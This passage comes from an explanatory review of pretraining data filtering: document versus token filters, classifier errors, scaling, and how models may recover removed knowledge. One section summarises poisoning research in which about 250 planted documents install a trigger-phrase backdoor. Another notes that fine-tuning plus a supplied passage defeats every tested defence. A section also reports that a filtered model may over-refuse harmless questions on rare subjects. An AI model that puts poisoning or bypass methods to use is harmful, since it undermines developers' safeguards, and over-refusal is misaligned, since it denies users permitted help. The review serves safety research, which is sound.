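O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text along with the size. Models this small show hardly any dangerous capability, so they used medicine as the forget domain. Biology was the closest subject in the retain domain. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary FineWeb did badly on medical tests, which would have left no medical ability for a filter to remove.

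The researchers compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens, and they tried two methods of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also skips that training, but it replaces each flagged token with a placeholder so the model never reads it.

The effect of filtering can be expressed as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* has the same loss on medical articles as an unfiltered model trained with compute *C*₀, the slowdown is *C* / *C*₀. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000.

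A rough conversion into model sizes makes these figures easier to picture. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered model is smaller by the square root of the slowdown:

- For document filtering, 1.8 billion / √30 is about 330 million parameters.
- For token removal, 1.8 billion / √7,000 is about 22 million parameters.

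The second figure is well below the smallest model in the series, which had 61 million parameters. The 7,000 therefore probably depends on extending the unfiltered models' curve beyond the sizes tested, and is safer to read as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

The gap between the two methods suggests how much a model can learn from fragments. The document classifier was more accurate when each was compared with its own labels, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier. But a document classifier can be right about a page and still let medical text through. One page in the classifiers' training data is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. It would be reasonable for a document filter to keep such a page, but a token filter can remove just those mentions and keep the rest.

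Part of the gap could come from the two filters' separate thresholds. To check this, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens each filter removed from 3% to 50% and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models equally bad at medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at biology.

The difference was smaller on exams. After some training on multiple-choice questions, all the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model trained on filtered documents did somewhat better than the token-filtered models on the licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU. On common health questions from the public, the token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model, and one model's answer described bone cysts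 as a type of bacteria. The paper reports the drop in correct answers as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

Even token filtering targets only an approximation of what the developer wants to remove. The classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but some text that isn't about medicine may also improve a model's medical ability. Rathi and Radford point out that the classifier could miss such text, and that making it more accurate on its own labels would not fix this.

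### Adding mistakes to the labels

Rathi and Radford also made their filter worse on purpose. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share, so that some medical tokens counted as non-medical and vice versa. They trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise.

The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels were themselves imperfect. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is:

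*e* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *ar*

The first term is the share of labels that were already wrong and stay wrong, and the second is the share that were correct until they were flipped. With *a* = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

The slowdown fell steeply as the error rate began to rise and then levelled off, roughly following a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the error rate, such as from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divides the slowdown by the same factor. A steep early fall would be expected if a model learns the most from its first examples of a subject. Since the measurements start at 11%, they don't show how much better a nearly perfect filter would do.

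A real filter's mistakes are systematic, unlike random flips. If a filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each medical token, a given run of ten has about a one in ten billion chance of getting through whole. The model gets isolated words from every part of medicine but almost never a complete sentence. A real filter is more likely to miss an entire passage or kind of document, such as lecture transcripts without the technical terms it detects.

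It isn't obvious which kind of error is worse. Suppose that a corpus has 100 pages on each of ten procedures and that a filter misses 10% of them:

- If the misses are random, about ten pages on every procedure remain.
- If the filter has a blind spot, all 100 pages on one procedure may remain, and none on the other nine.

Because the first examples teach the most, the random leftovers might well raise the average score over all ten procedures more than the blind spot would. But the blind spot leaves in all the web's text about one procedure, and a test that covers all ten would barely show the difference. Experiments with random noise may therefore overstate how much errors harm average scores and understate how much a model can learn about a subject its filter never recognises.

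### Making up for a poor classifier

If a developer can't make a classifier more accurate, Rathi and Radford suggest setting its threshold for very high recall and accepting that it will wrongly remove a lot of other text. Suppose medicine makes up 5% of a billion tokens, and a strict setting removes 99% of the medical tokens and 60% of the rest. That leaves 0.5 million medical tokens and 380 million others, so medicine's share falls from 5% to 0.13%. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what is left.

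In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better combination of poor medical prediction and good general prediction, provided the model was large enough. At any given size, however, stricter filtering also made the models worse at non-medical text.

This result supports the claim about poor classifiers only indirectly. The researchers varied the threshold of their best classifier, and a good classifier with a low threshold still ranks most medical tokens above most others. A classifier that gives some kinds of medical text very low scores would keep missing them until the threshold was low enough to remove almost everything.

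The argument also assumes that a large model can learn biology or history from the small amount of text left after filtering. If so, it may also be able to learn medicine from the small amount that slips through. The strategy works only as long as much less forbidden text than permitted text remains.

### Spanish stories that a filter missed

Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish. The two versions together came to about 1.2 billion tokens. Spanish was the forget domain, and the researchers chose what share of the Spanish stories a simulated filter would miss, so they knew exactly how much forbidden text remained. They then trained a 64-million-parameter model on the English stories and the missed Spanish ones.

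With plain filtering, the model became much better at predicting Spanish even when the filter missed only a small share of the Spanish stories. Ordinary training doesn't reduce the influence of a wrongly kept document, so the model learned as much from each missed story as it would have with no filter. The researchers used the test to argue for another method, which confines what a model learns about a subject to a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

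A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish stories still left about 7 million tokens of Spanish, or 1.5% of all the text the model trained on. In the example with 82,000 wrongly kept documents, those documents make up about 0.02% of the biology-filtered corpus, a share about 70 times smaller. Spanish may also be unusually easy to learn from leftover text here, because the model had already trained on the same simple stories in English and mainly had to learn new words for them.

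The same researchers also tested filtering with a real classifier, which makes natural errors. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia after removing the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology. An unfiltered model could match the filtered model's loss on biology with about 5% of the compute, a slowdown of about 20-fold. Also removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which should have contained much of the leftover biology, lowered this only to about 4%, a 25-fold slowdown.

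Both figures are close to the 30 that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ, but the figures suggest that document filtering substantially reduces what a small model learns about the filtered subject without eliminating it.

### Planted documents

Some of the strongest evidence that a small amount of text can influence a large model comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

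About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their training data, only 0.00016% of the tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset this dilution because they can learn from fewer examples.

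Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that larger models need more accurate filters. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If a corpus has *N* documents, a share π of them are targets, and the filter's recall is *r*, it wrongly keeps π(1 − *r*)*N* documents. To hold that number at some limit *K*, the filter's miss rate has to be:

1 − *r* = *K* / (π*N*)

The permitted miss rate is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the corpus. With 410 million documents, a base rate of 1% and a limit of 250 missed documents, the filter could miss only 0.006% of the targets, a recall of 99.994%. For a corpus ten times as large, the recall would have to be 99.9994%. No filter described so far has a recall close to either figure.

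But there is little reason to think that 250 is the right limit for stray text. The planted documents all repeated the same link between one phrase and one simple response, and nothing else in the corpus contradicted it. Each stray article about virology may state a fact that none of the others repeats. To learn the subject from them, a model has to learn thousands of separate things and how they fit together.

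The backdoor also weakened in some experiments when training continued on clean text alone. The poisoning results do show that dilution in a huge corpus gives no protection by itself. A developer can't assume that 82,000 documents are harmless just because they make up one in several thousand.

### A wider gap does not mean less knowledge

So far, the scaling experiments seem to contradict the worry about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from both document and token filtering rose with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also concludes that data filtering "scales favorably", in experiments on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

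The trend also appears in protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. Their performance on other proteins hardly changed.

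In all these studies, however, "more effective" describes the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. The gap can widen while the filtered model goes on learning more about the forbidden subject. Suppose that the loss on the forget domain follows a power law in compute *C*, with exponent *b* for unfiltered models and a smaller exponent *b*′ for filtered ones:

unfiltered loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

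filtered loss = *a*′ × *C*^(−*b*′)

Setting the filtered loss equal to that of an unfiltered model with compute *C*₀ and solving for the slowdown gives:

*C* / *C*₀ = (*a*′ / *a*)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *b*′/*b*)

Because *b*′ is smaller than *b*, the slowdown rises with compute. With invented values of *b* = 0.1 and *b*′ = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by ten. The filter is then much more effective by that measure, but the filtered model's loss on the forget domain also falls by 21%, compared with 37% for the unfiltered model.

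The protein models behaved similarly. In one test, Maiwald and colleagues checked how well each model ranked mutations by their measured effects. The rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models improved about a third as much, even though their training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. Some of that improvement may have come from similar proteins in other organisms, and some from better modelling of proteins in general.

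A developer worried about misuse needs to know what the filtered model can do. Even if it trails far behind an unfiltered model, it could become good enough to be dangerous. The favourable scaling results are therefore compatible with the worry about text that slips through the filter.

In fine-tuning experiments on the protein models, larger filtered models improved faster per training step on text from the forget domain, as feared. But they also started further behind unfiltered models of the same size and needed more tokens in total to catch up. Rathi and Radford found instead that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining. They had trained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

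### Beyond 7 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the favourable trend could reverse. Sufficiently capable models might work out a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, in which case filtering would become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. They call for experiments on models above 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues also left the question of scale to future work.

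Public experiments have not yet reached the scale of the largest current pretraining runs. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reviewed related work that included scaling studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters and the single comparison at 6.9 billion. The poisoning study reached 13 billion, but with planted text. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly one sixteen-thousandth of what Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest current runs. Extending any trend from these experiments to that scale is a guess.

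The experiments also differ from a leading developer's situation because both relied on labellers more capable in the subject than the new model to decide what counted as forbidden. Rathi and Radford's classifier was smaller than their largest models, but it learned from labels that much more capable models had helped to produce. O'Brien and colleagues used a labeller ten times the size of the models they trained. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no such labeller, and Rathi and Radford expect the necessary difference in ability to become harder to find as models grow. Errors in that setting could involve text whose significance only the new model can recognise, a kind of error that neither experiment contained.

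Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful if the trend did reverse. A model that had to piece a dangerous subject together from fragments would need to reason about it at length before answering. The classifiers that monitor a deployed model would then have much more text from which to detect what the user was asking for.

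## What a stronger model can recover of text that was removed

A large model is more capable than the classifier that selected its training text, but wrongly removed documents are much harder for it to correct for than wrong labels. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels comes to outperform the weaker model, seems to suggest that a large model could correct some of its classifier's mistakes. But the weaker model's mistakes in that research are wrong labels rather than missing documents.

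### Wrong labels and missing documents

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model (the student) on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers. They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the comparison model the student had closed:

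gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (comparison model − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the comparison model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it was trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%.

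Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given it good internal representations of the task, so the labels only have to bring these out. The student also trains on every example, including the mislabelled ones. If the teacher gives opposite labels to two nearly identical film reviews, the student may learn a better rule that fits most of the labels. Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although the researchers trained all of them to imitate the teacher.

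Students still agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. This danger is greatest when the teacher's mistakes are systematic and easy to learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training a student on weak labels for too long.

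A filter labels each document "keep" or "remove", and the larger model is trained only on those marked "keep". If the filter kept one page on repairing a pump and removed an almost identical one, the model can't detect the inconsistency because it was trained on only one of the pages. If a whole subject was missing from pretraining, the model may also have no knowledge of it for later training to elicit.

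The closest parallel to filtering is a teacher that leaves some examples unlabeled, so the student doesn't train on them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains that the student can still do well on those examples. The paper describes a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that sees only word counts can fit these labels perfectly using those two words alone, but it then has to guess on all the other reviews. A simple classifier built on a pretrained text encoder does reasonably well on the other reviews, presumably because the encoder represents "superb" and "incredible" similarly.

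Their proof requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours, such as paraphrases, among the correctly labelled ones. Take any group *U* that makes up more than some minimum share of the unlabelled examples. For a constant *c*, the condition is roughly:

share of correctly labelled examples that are neighbours of *U* > *c* × share of unlabelled examples that are in *U*

If the student usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer, it can't be wrong about many unlabelled examples without also being wrong about many labelled ones, which training discourages. By analogy, a model can probably make up for a removed document if similar documents remain, but not for a whole subject if the filter removed everything close to it. Even this analogy overstates how much a model can recover after filtering, because the encoder had already trained on ordinary text, which would have included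 words like "superb".

### Weighting the surviving documents

A developer who knows how often a filter keeps each kind of document can undo some of the damage by giving the survivors more weight. Suppose that a crawl has *N* documents, of which a share *p*(*x*) are of kind *x*, and that this kind has a retention rate of *r*(*x*). On average, *N* × *p*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) of them survive. If the developer counts each survivor 1/*r*(*x*) times, the total is:

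*N* × *p*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) × 1/*r*(*x*) = *N* × *p*(*x*)

This is the number in the original crawl, so weighting by inverse retention restores the original composition on average.

Reweighting can't work if *r*(*x*) is zero, because no documents of that kind survive to be reweighted. The filtered corpus would be identical whether the crawl had contained ten of them or ten million. Lang and colleagues similarly point out that when a teacher never labels some examples, reweighting the training examples doesn't help if they don't overlap at all with the unlabeled ones.

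Here is an example with invented numbers, for a crawl of 1 million documents:

| Kind of document | In the crawl | Retention rate | Survivors | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic articles | 600,000 | 50% | 300,000 | 2 | 600,000 |
| Forum advice | 390,000 | 2% | 7,800 | 50 | 390,000 |
| Interview transcripts | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

Filtering cuts the forums' share from 39% to 2.5%, and weighting brings it back to 39%. Filtering also removes all of the transcripts, which had a 1% share, so no choice of weights can restore them.

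Even for the forums, weighting restores the amount of text but not its variety. Suppose ten forum posts explain a particular repair, and each has an independent 2% chance of surviving. There is an 82% chance that all ten disappear. If one survives, it counts as fifty posts, so the weighted corpus has five times the original amount of text about that repair. Across many such repairs, the average amount of text is right, but most of the repairs are missing.

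In practice, a weight of 50 could mean training on a document fifty times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reported good results from ten passes over a filtered corpus, but fifty passes over the same few thousand posts would be a much harsher test.

Developers also can't correct for most filters by weighting each surviving document by the inverse of its chance of being kept, because a fixed threshold makes that chance either 1 or 0. GPT-3's filter is an exception because it was partly random. Under OpenAI's setting of α = 9, a document that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance of surviving, so a developer could in principle give each such survivor a weight of 512.

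With a fixed threshold, a developer can weight only whole groups, such as forum posts, and has to assume that the text that was kept resembles the text that was rejected. If the filter kept the 2% of posts that read most like an encyclopedia, weighting them by 50 gives the model a lot of encyclopedic forum advice and no chatty advice. The developer also has to apply the weights before training, because the surviving text doesn't include the retention rates the model would need to make the correction itself.

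### Piecing together scattered hints

Removing every document that states a fact may still leave documents that imply it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can work out a fact that no single training document contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave the approximate distance or direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none identified City 50337 as Paris.

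The researchers trained ten models, each on about 5,000 statements per place. When asked which city a made-up name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also connect the city with facts learned earlier. When asked about the local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the other options, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%.

The inference seems to have happened during training. GPT-3.5 failed at the city task when the researchers instead included up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

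Another experiment required models to combine evidence from many documents. The researchers trained each model on individual tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, using the probabilities that each model gave for the two biases.

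The results were unreliable on harder tasks. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions could often write down a simple one, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. That is little reassurance about today's much more capable models, especially since the GPT-4 comparison suggests that the ability may improve with scale.

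Recovering a filtered subject differs from identifying City 50337 in two ways. The hints about the city came in thousands of statements that all used the same label, while the hints left by a filter are scattered among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 had also already been trained on text about Paris, so it only had to link a new name to that city. If a filter had removed all text about Paris, the distances would still show that there was a city at that spot, but not what people eat there.

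Researchers later found that models make similar inferences about behaviour. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. Another model they trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training text to draw conclusions about examples of behaviour they see later. In these cases too, the developers supplied plenty of consistent evidence through fine-tuning, whereas a filter is meant to leave as little evidence as possible.

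Small models trained on filtered data seem to have inferred little of what was removed. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had seen ordinary biology, yet scored at about chance on the cloze test. When Shilov and colleagues removed subjects close to biology too, the model was only slightly weaker at biology than when they removed biology alone. If it had been reconstructing biology from those subjects, removing them should have made a larger difference. Larger models may be better at such inferences.

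### Working from general principles

A capable model might also derive removed knowledge without specific hints. People invented every existing dangerous technology without first reading a description of it, so a model that is intelligent enough and understands the underlying science could in principle do the same.

How much removed knowledge a model can derive depends on how much of it follows from the text that remains. A model that knows algebra can rederive a formula missing from its corpus, but general chemistry won't reveal a drug side effect that doctors discovered only in a clinical trial. The essay *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) suggests the term "inductive closure" for everything that a dataset implies when taken as a whole. It argues that models should be able to derive new knowledge by combining what people have already written, but says it is uncertain whether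 larger pretraining runs would yield something substantially greater than the dataset.

If a model can derive a dangerous procedure from general principles, a filter that removes only hazardous text will not be enough to stop it. The developer would also have to remove the principles, which could mean much of ordinary biology or chemistry, and the model would then be far less useful to scientists.

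### Putting the text in front of the model

A model can recover removed knowledge much more easily if someone puts the text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well. Filtering had kept the models from learning the facts but had not damaged their ability to understand text about them.

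Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. It stopped filtered models from using the passage, which makes it a useful complement to filtering. But every defence tested failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model on the removed subject and supplied the passage.

These questions tested simple reading comprehension. Someone planning a dangerous project would need the model to combine many sources and notice gaps in them, which may require background knowledge that the filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That argument weakens as models get better at finding and combining sources, because a model might then be able to combine a hundred papers in ways its user could not.

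A developer can also benefit from this ability. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only, or train the removed text back into a separate version. Rathi and Radford expect this retraining to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

Search works equally well for knowledge that a quality filter removed by mistake. If the pump-repair pages are still on the web, a model with a search tool can find them. Search helps less with knowledge that comes from long exposure. A few pages of African American Language in a prompt are a poor substitute for training on millions of sentences in the dialect.

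### Knowing that something is missing

A model or its user can look for a missing fact only after detecting that it is missing. The remaining text often shows that something is missing. A corpus with no pages about a certain city may still mention it in flight timetables and football results, so the model can learn that the city exists and that it has little other information about the city. But if a repair technique was mentioned only in forum posts that the filter rejected, nothing in the corpus suggests that there is a technique to look for.

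A model may also answer fluently without the relevant knowledge. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some of the answers were mostly coherent but entirely false. One answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A reader who did not know that the developer had filtered out medical text would have no reason to attribute this to a gap in the training data.

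A model that gives a false answer like this may still have an internal sign of the gap in its knowledge, since a small model may have had little training in admitting ignorance. Rathi and Radford looked for such a sign by training a linear probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activations, to separate medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A filtered model can therefore represent that a text is medical even if it can't answer questions about it.

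### Recognising and refusing what the filter removed

Developers often want a model to recognise dangerous or abusive text so that it can refuse a request or warn the user. Removing all such text from the corpus could make this harder. Rathi and Radford cite evidence for this from Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025). Models trained on a smaller proportion of toxic text were worse at judging whether new text was toxic, and it could be harder to get them to refuse toxic requests correctly.

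Rathi and Radford tested whether the same thing happens with medicine. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse health questions and answer general ones. They then tried new questions of both kinds:

- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and showed no notable increase in refusals of general questions.
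- The model trained with loss masking, which still reads the medical tokens, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also left general questions alone.
- The model trained with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford reconcile the success of token filtering with the results on toxicity by arguing that the two tasks are different. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can learn to refuse by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses words that the model has already seen in harmless contexts, so familiarity is little help, and the model has to learn which combinations of words are abusive.

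If this is right, a filtered model should have trouble telling one removed subject from another, because both are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to separate neurology from infectious disease, and the probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. A developer who filtered out all of medicine would therefore struggle to make the model refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering those about neurology.

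The same explanation may account for the poor result with document filtering. A document filter leaves some medical words in the pages it keeps and removes many ordinary words along with the medical ones, so the split between familiar and unfamiliar text no longer matches the split between medical and non-medical text.

A model that has learned to refuse unfamiliar text might refuse harmless questions about any subject that was rare in its corpus, including subjects that a quality filter removed by mistake. This experiment was unlikely to reveal that risk, because its general questions came from Alpaca, a broad collection of instructions that probably included few such subjects.

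O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflict differently, by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Facts about virology are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. A tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, so it can emerge from the rest of the corpus. A model may also need examples of such behaviour to learn to avoid it.

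Tests on models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out harmful text in general, support this. Variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could still draw out more. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that removing a technical subject successfully is weak evidence that filtering will remove a bad habit.

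### The same ability helps one filter and harms another

A developer wants a model to recover as much as possible of the useful knowledge that a quality filter wrongly removed, but none of the dangerous knowledge that a hazard filter deliberately removed. A model that can reconstruct a lost repair technique from scattered hints, or learn it from a page in the prompt, can use the same skills on a hazardous procedure.

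In practice, a stronger model may recover more of the hazardous knowledge that a filter removed than of the harmless knowledge removed with it. Someone who wants to misuse the model knows which subject to ask about and has a reason to find the relevant papers and put them in the prompt. Someone asking how to fix a pump may accept a plausible wrong answer without suspecting that there is a better one. A closed-book exam can therefore make a hazard filter look safer than it is, so developers should also test the filtered model with search tools and plenty of time to reason.

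## Whether a stronger classifier, or a method other than deletion, does better

In several experiments, a small classifier matched or beat a much larger one, so replacing a weak gatekeeper with a larger model may not reduce its mistakes. The examples the classifier learned from mattered more than its size. Developers can also use less drastic methods than deleting whole documents, which changes how much harm each mistake does.

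### Small selectors that do well

When Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM, they compared fastText with six other ways of selecting documents. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged its scores on 22 tasks:

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| fastText | 30.2 |
| Confidence of a 154-million-parameter language model when predicting the document | 29.2 |
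| Accuracy of the same model's predictions (perplexity) | 29.0 |
| Asking a language model whether the document is useful | 28.6 |
| No further selection | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on a text encoder | 27.2 |
| Removing documents with similar content | 27.1 |
| Links from other pages (PageRank) | 26.1 |

fastText won although it needs far less computation than any method that runs a language model. The comparison probably favoured it, because Li and colleagues had chosen its reference set by benchmark results. That choice mattered a great deal. With 7-billion-parameter models, fastText scored 41.0 with the chosen reference set, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone.

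Agreement with human readers did not predict which filter would work best. Sixteen AI students and professors judged about 500 documents, three to each document. Li and colleagues measured how often each filter ranked a document the readers had approved above one they had rejected. The prompted language model ranked the approved document higher about 82% of the time, and the best and worst fastText filters both did about 73% of the time. Yet the model trained on the prompted model's selection scored about 28.5, while the one trained on the best fastText filter's selection scored over 31.

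A selector can also be much smaller than the model it selects for. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, used models with 150 million parameters to choose text for one with 1.2 billion. They trained a small model on general web text, then made a copy and trained it further on a sample of the target, such as books. Each document's score is the difference between the two models' predictions:

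score = log(probability under the target model) − log(probability under the general model)

This favours text that is more typical of the target than of the web, as does the ratio behind a reference-set classifier. When the target was books, the 1.2-billion-parameter model needed one twenty-fifth as much selected text as random text to predict books equally well. When the target was eight multiple-choice benchmarks, it needed one-eleventh as much.

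The saving in compute was smaller, because the small models had to score many documents for each one they kept. When they kept one token in 16, the whole procedure took about a fifth as much compute as random selection for books and under two-fifths as much for the benchmarks. Scoring the candidates took about twice as much compute as training the large model on the documents they kept.

How the researchers used the small models also mattered. In a test with 150-million-parameter models, compared with using random text, selecting text by the difference between the two predictions raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.8 points, while selecting by the target model's prediction alone lowered it by 0.3 points.

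These results show that a weak selector can be useful, but they leave open whether a stronger one would do better, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not try larger selectors for the same model. Quality filtering is also easier than hazard filtering, because a quality filter can lose many good documents and still raise the average quality, whereas a hazard filter has to find nearly all of a rare class.

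### A better test score and a worse filter

Anthropic tried a stronger classifier on a hazard filter, and the result got worse. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built several kinds of classifier:

- a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text;
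- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, in two versions;
- a pair of models, one specialised in harmful text, which flagged a document if the specialised model predicted it much better than the ordinary one;
- fastText;
- a list of names that warrant caution in this field.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had language models write some. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to answer, and gave questions from WMDP to a version of it trained to be helpful without refusing. The two highest F1 scores on these synthetic documents were the ones mentioned earlier, 0.96 for the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.94 for the small model.

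Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model. They also tested adding the list of names in parallel and the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. They pretrained models from scratch on the filtered text and compared their accuracy on WMDP with their accuracy on harmless science. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so every model trained on the same number of examples.

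Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse. The resulting models scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: real web documents differ from the synthetic ones the prompted model had done well on, and the boundary of harmful content may be hard to describe in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The second step may also have lowered recall, as requiring two classifiers to agree usually does. None of this explains why the score was higher than the unfiltered model's, but that difference may be noise.

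The researchers chose the small classifier alone. At one threshold, filtering with it lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, harmless science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The researchers also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that they contained the intended material, which is evidence of good precision but doesn't measure recall.

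### Building a small specialist

Rathi and Radford improved their medical-text classifier mainly by changing what it had trained on and how. They needed a label for every token, which was impractical to get from people, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. Claude models described the features of Gemma 2 9B and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would be included and not just the last word.

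Running this procedure over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained small classifiers on 8.2 million labelled tokens. Each classifier was a linear formula applied to the output of a pretrained model. The changes below are cumulative:

| Underlying model | F1, validation set | F1, web test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
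| New 65-million-parameter encoder, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and one backwards | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
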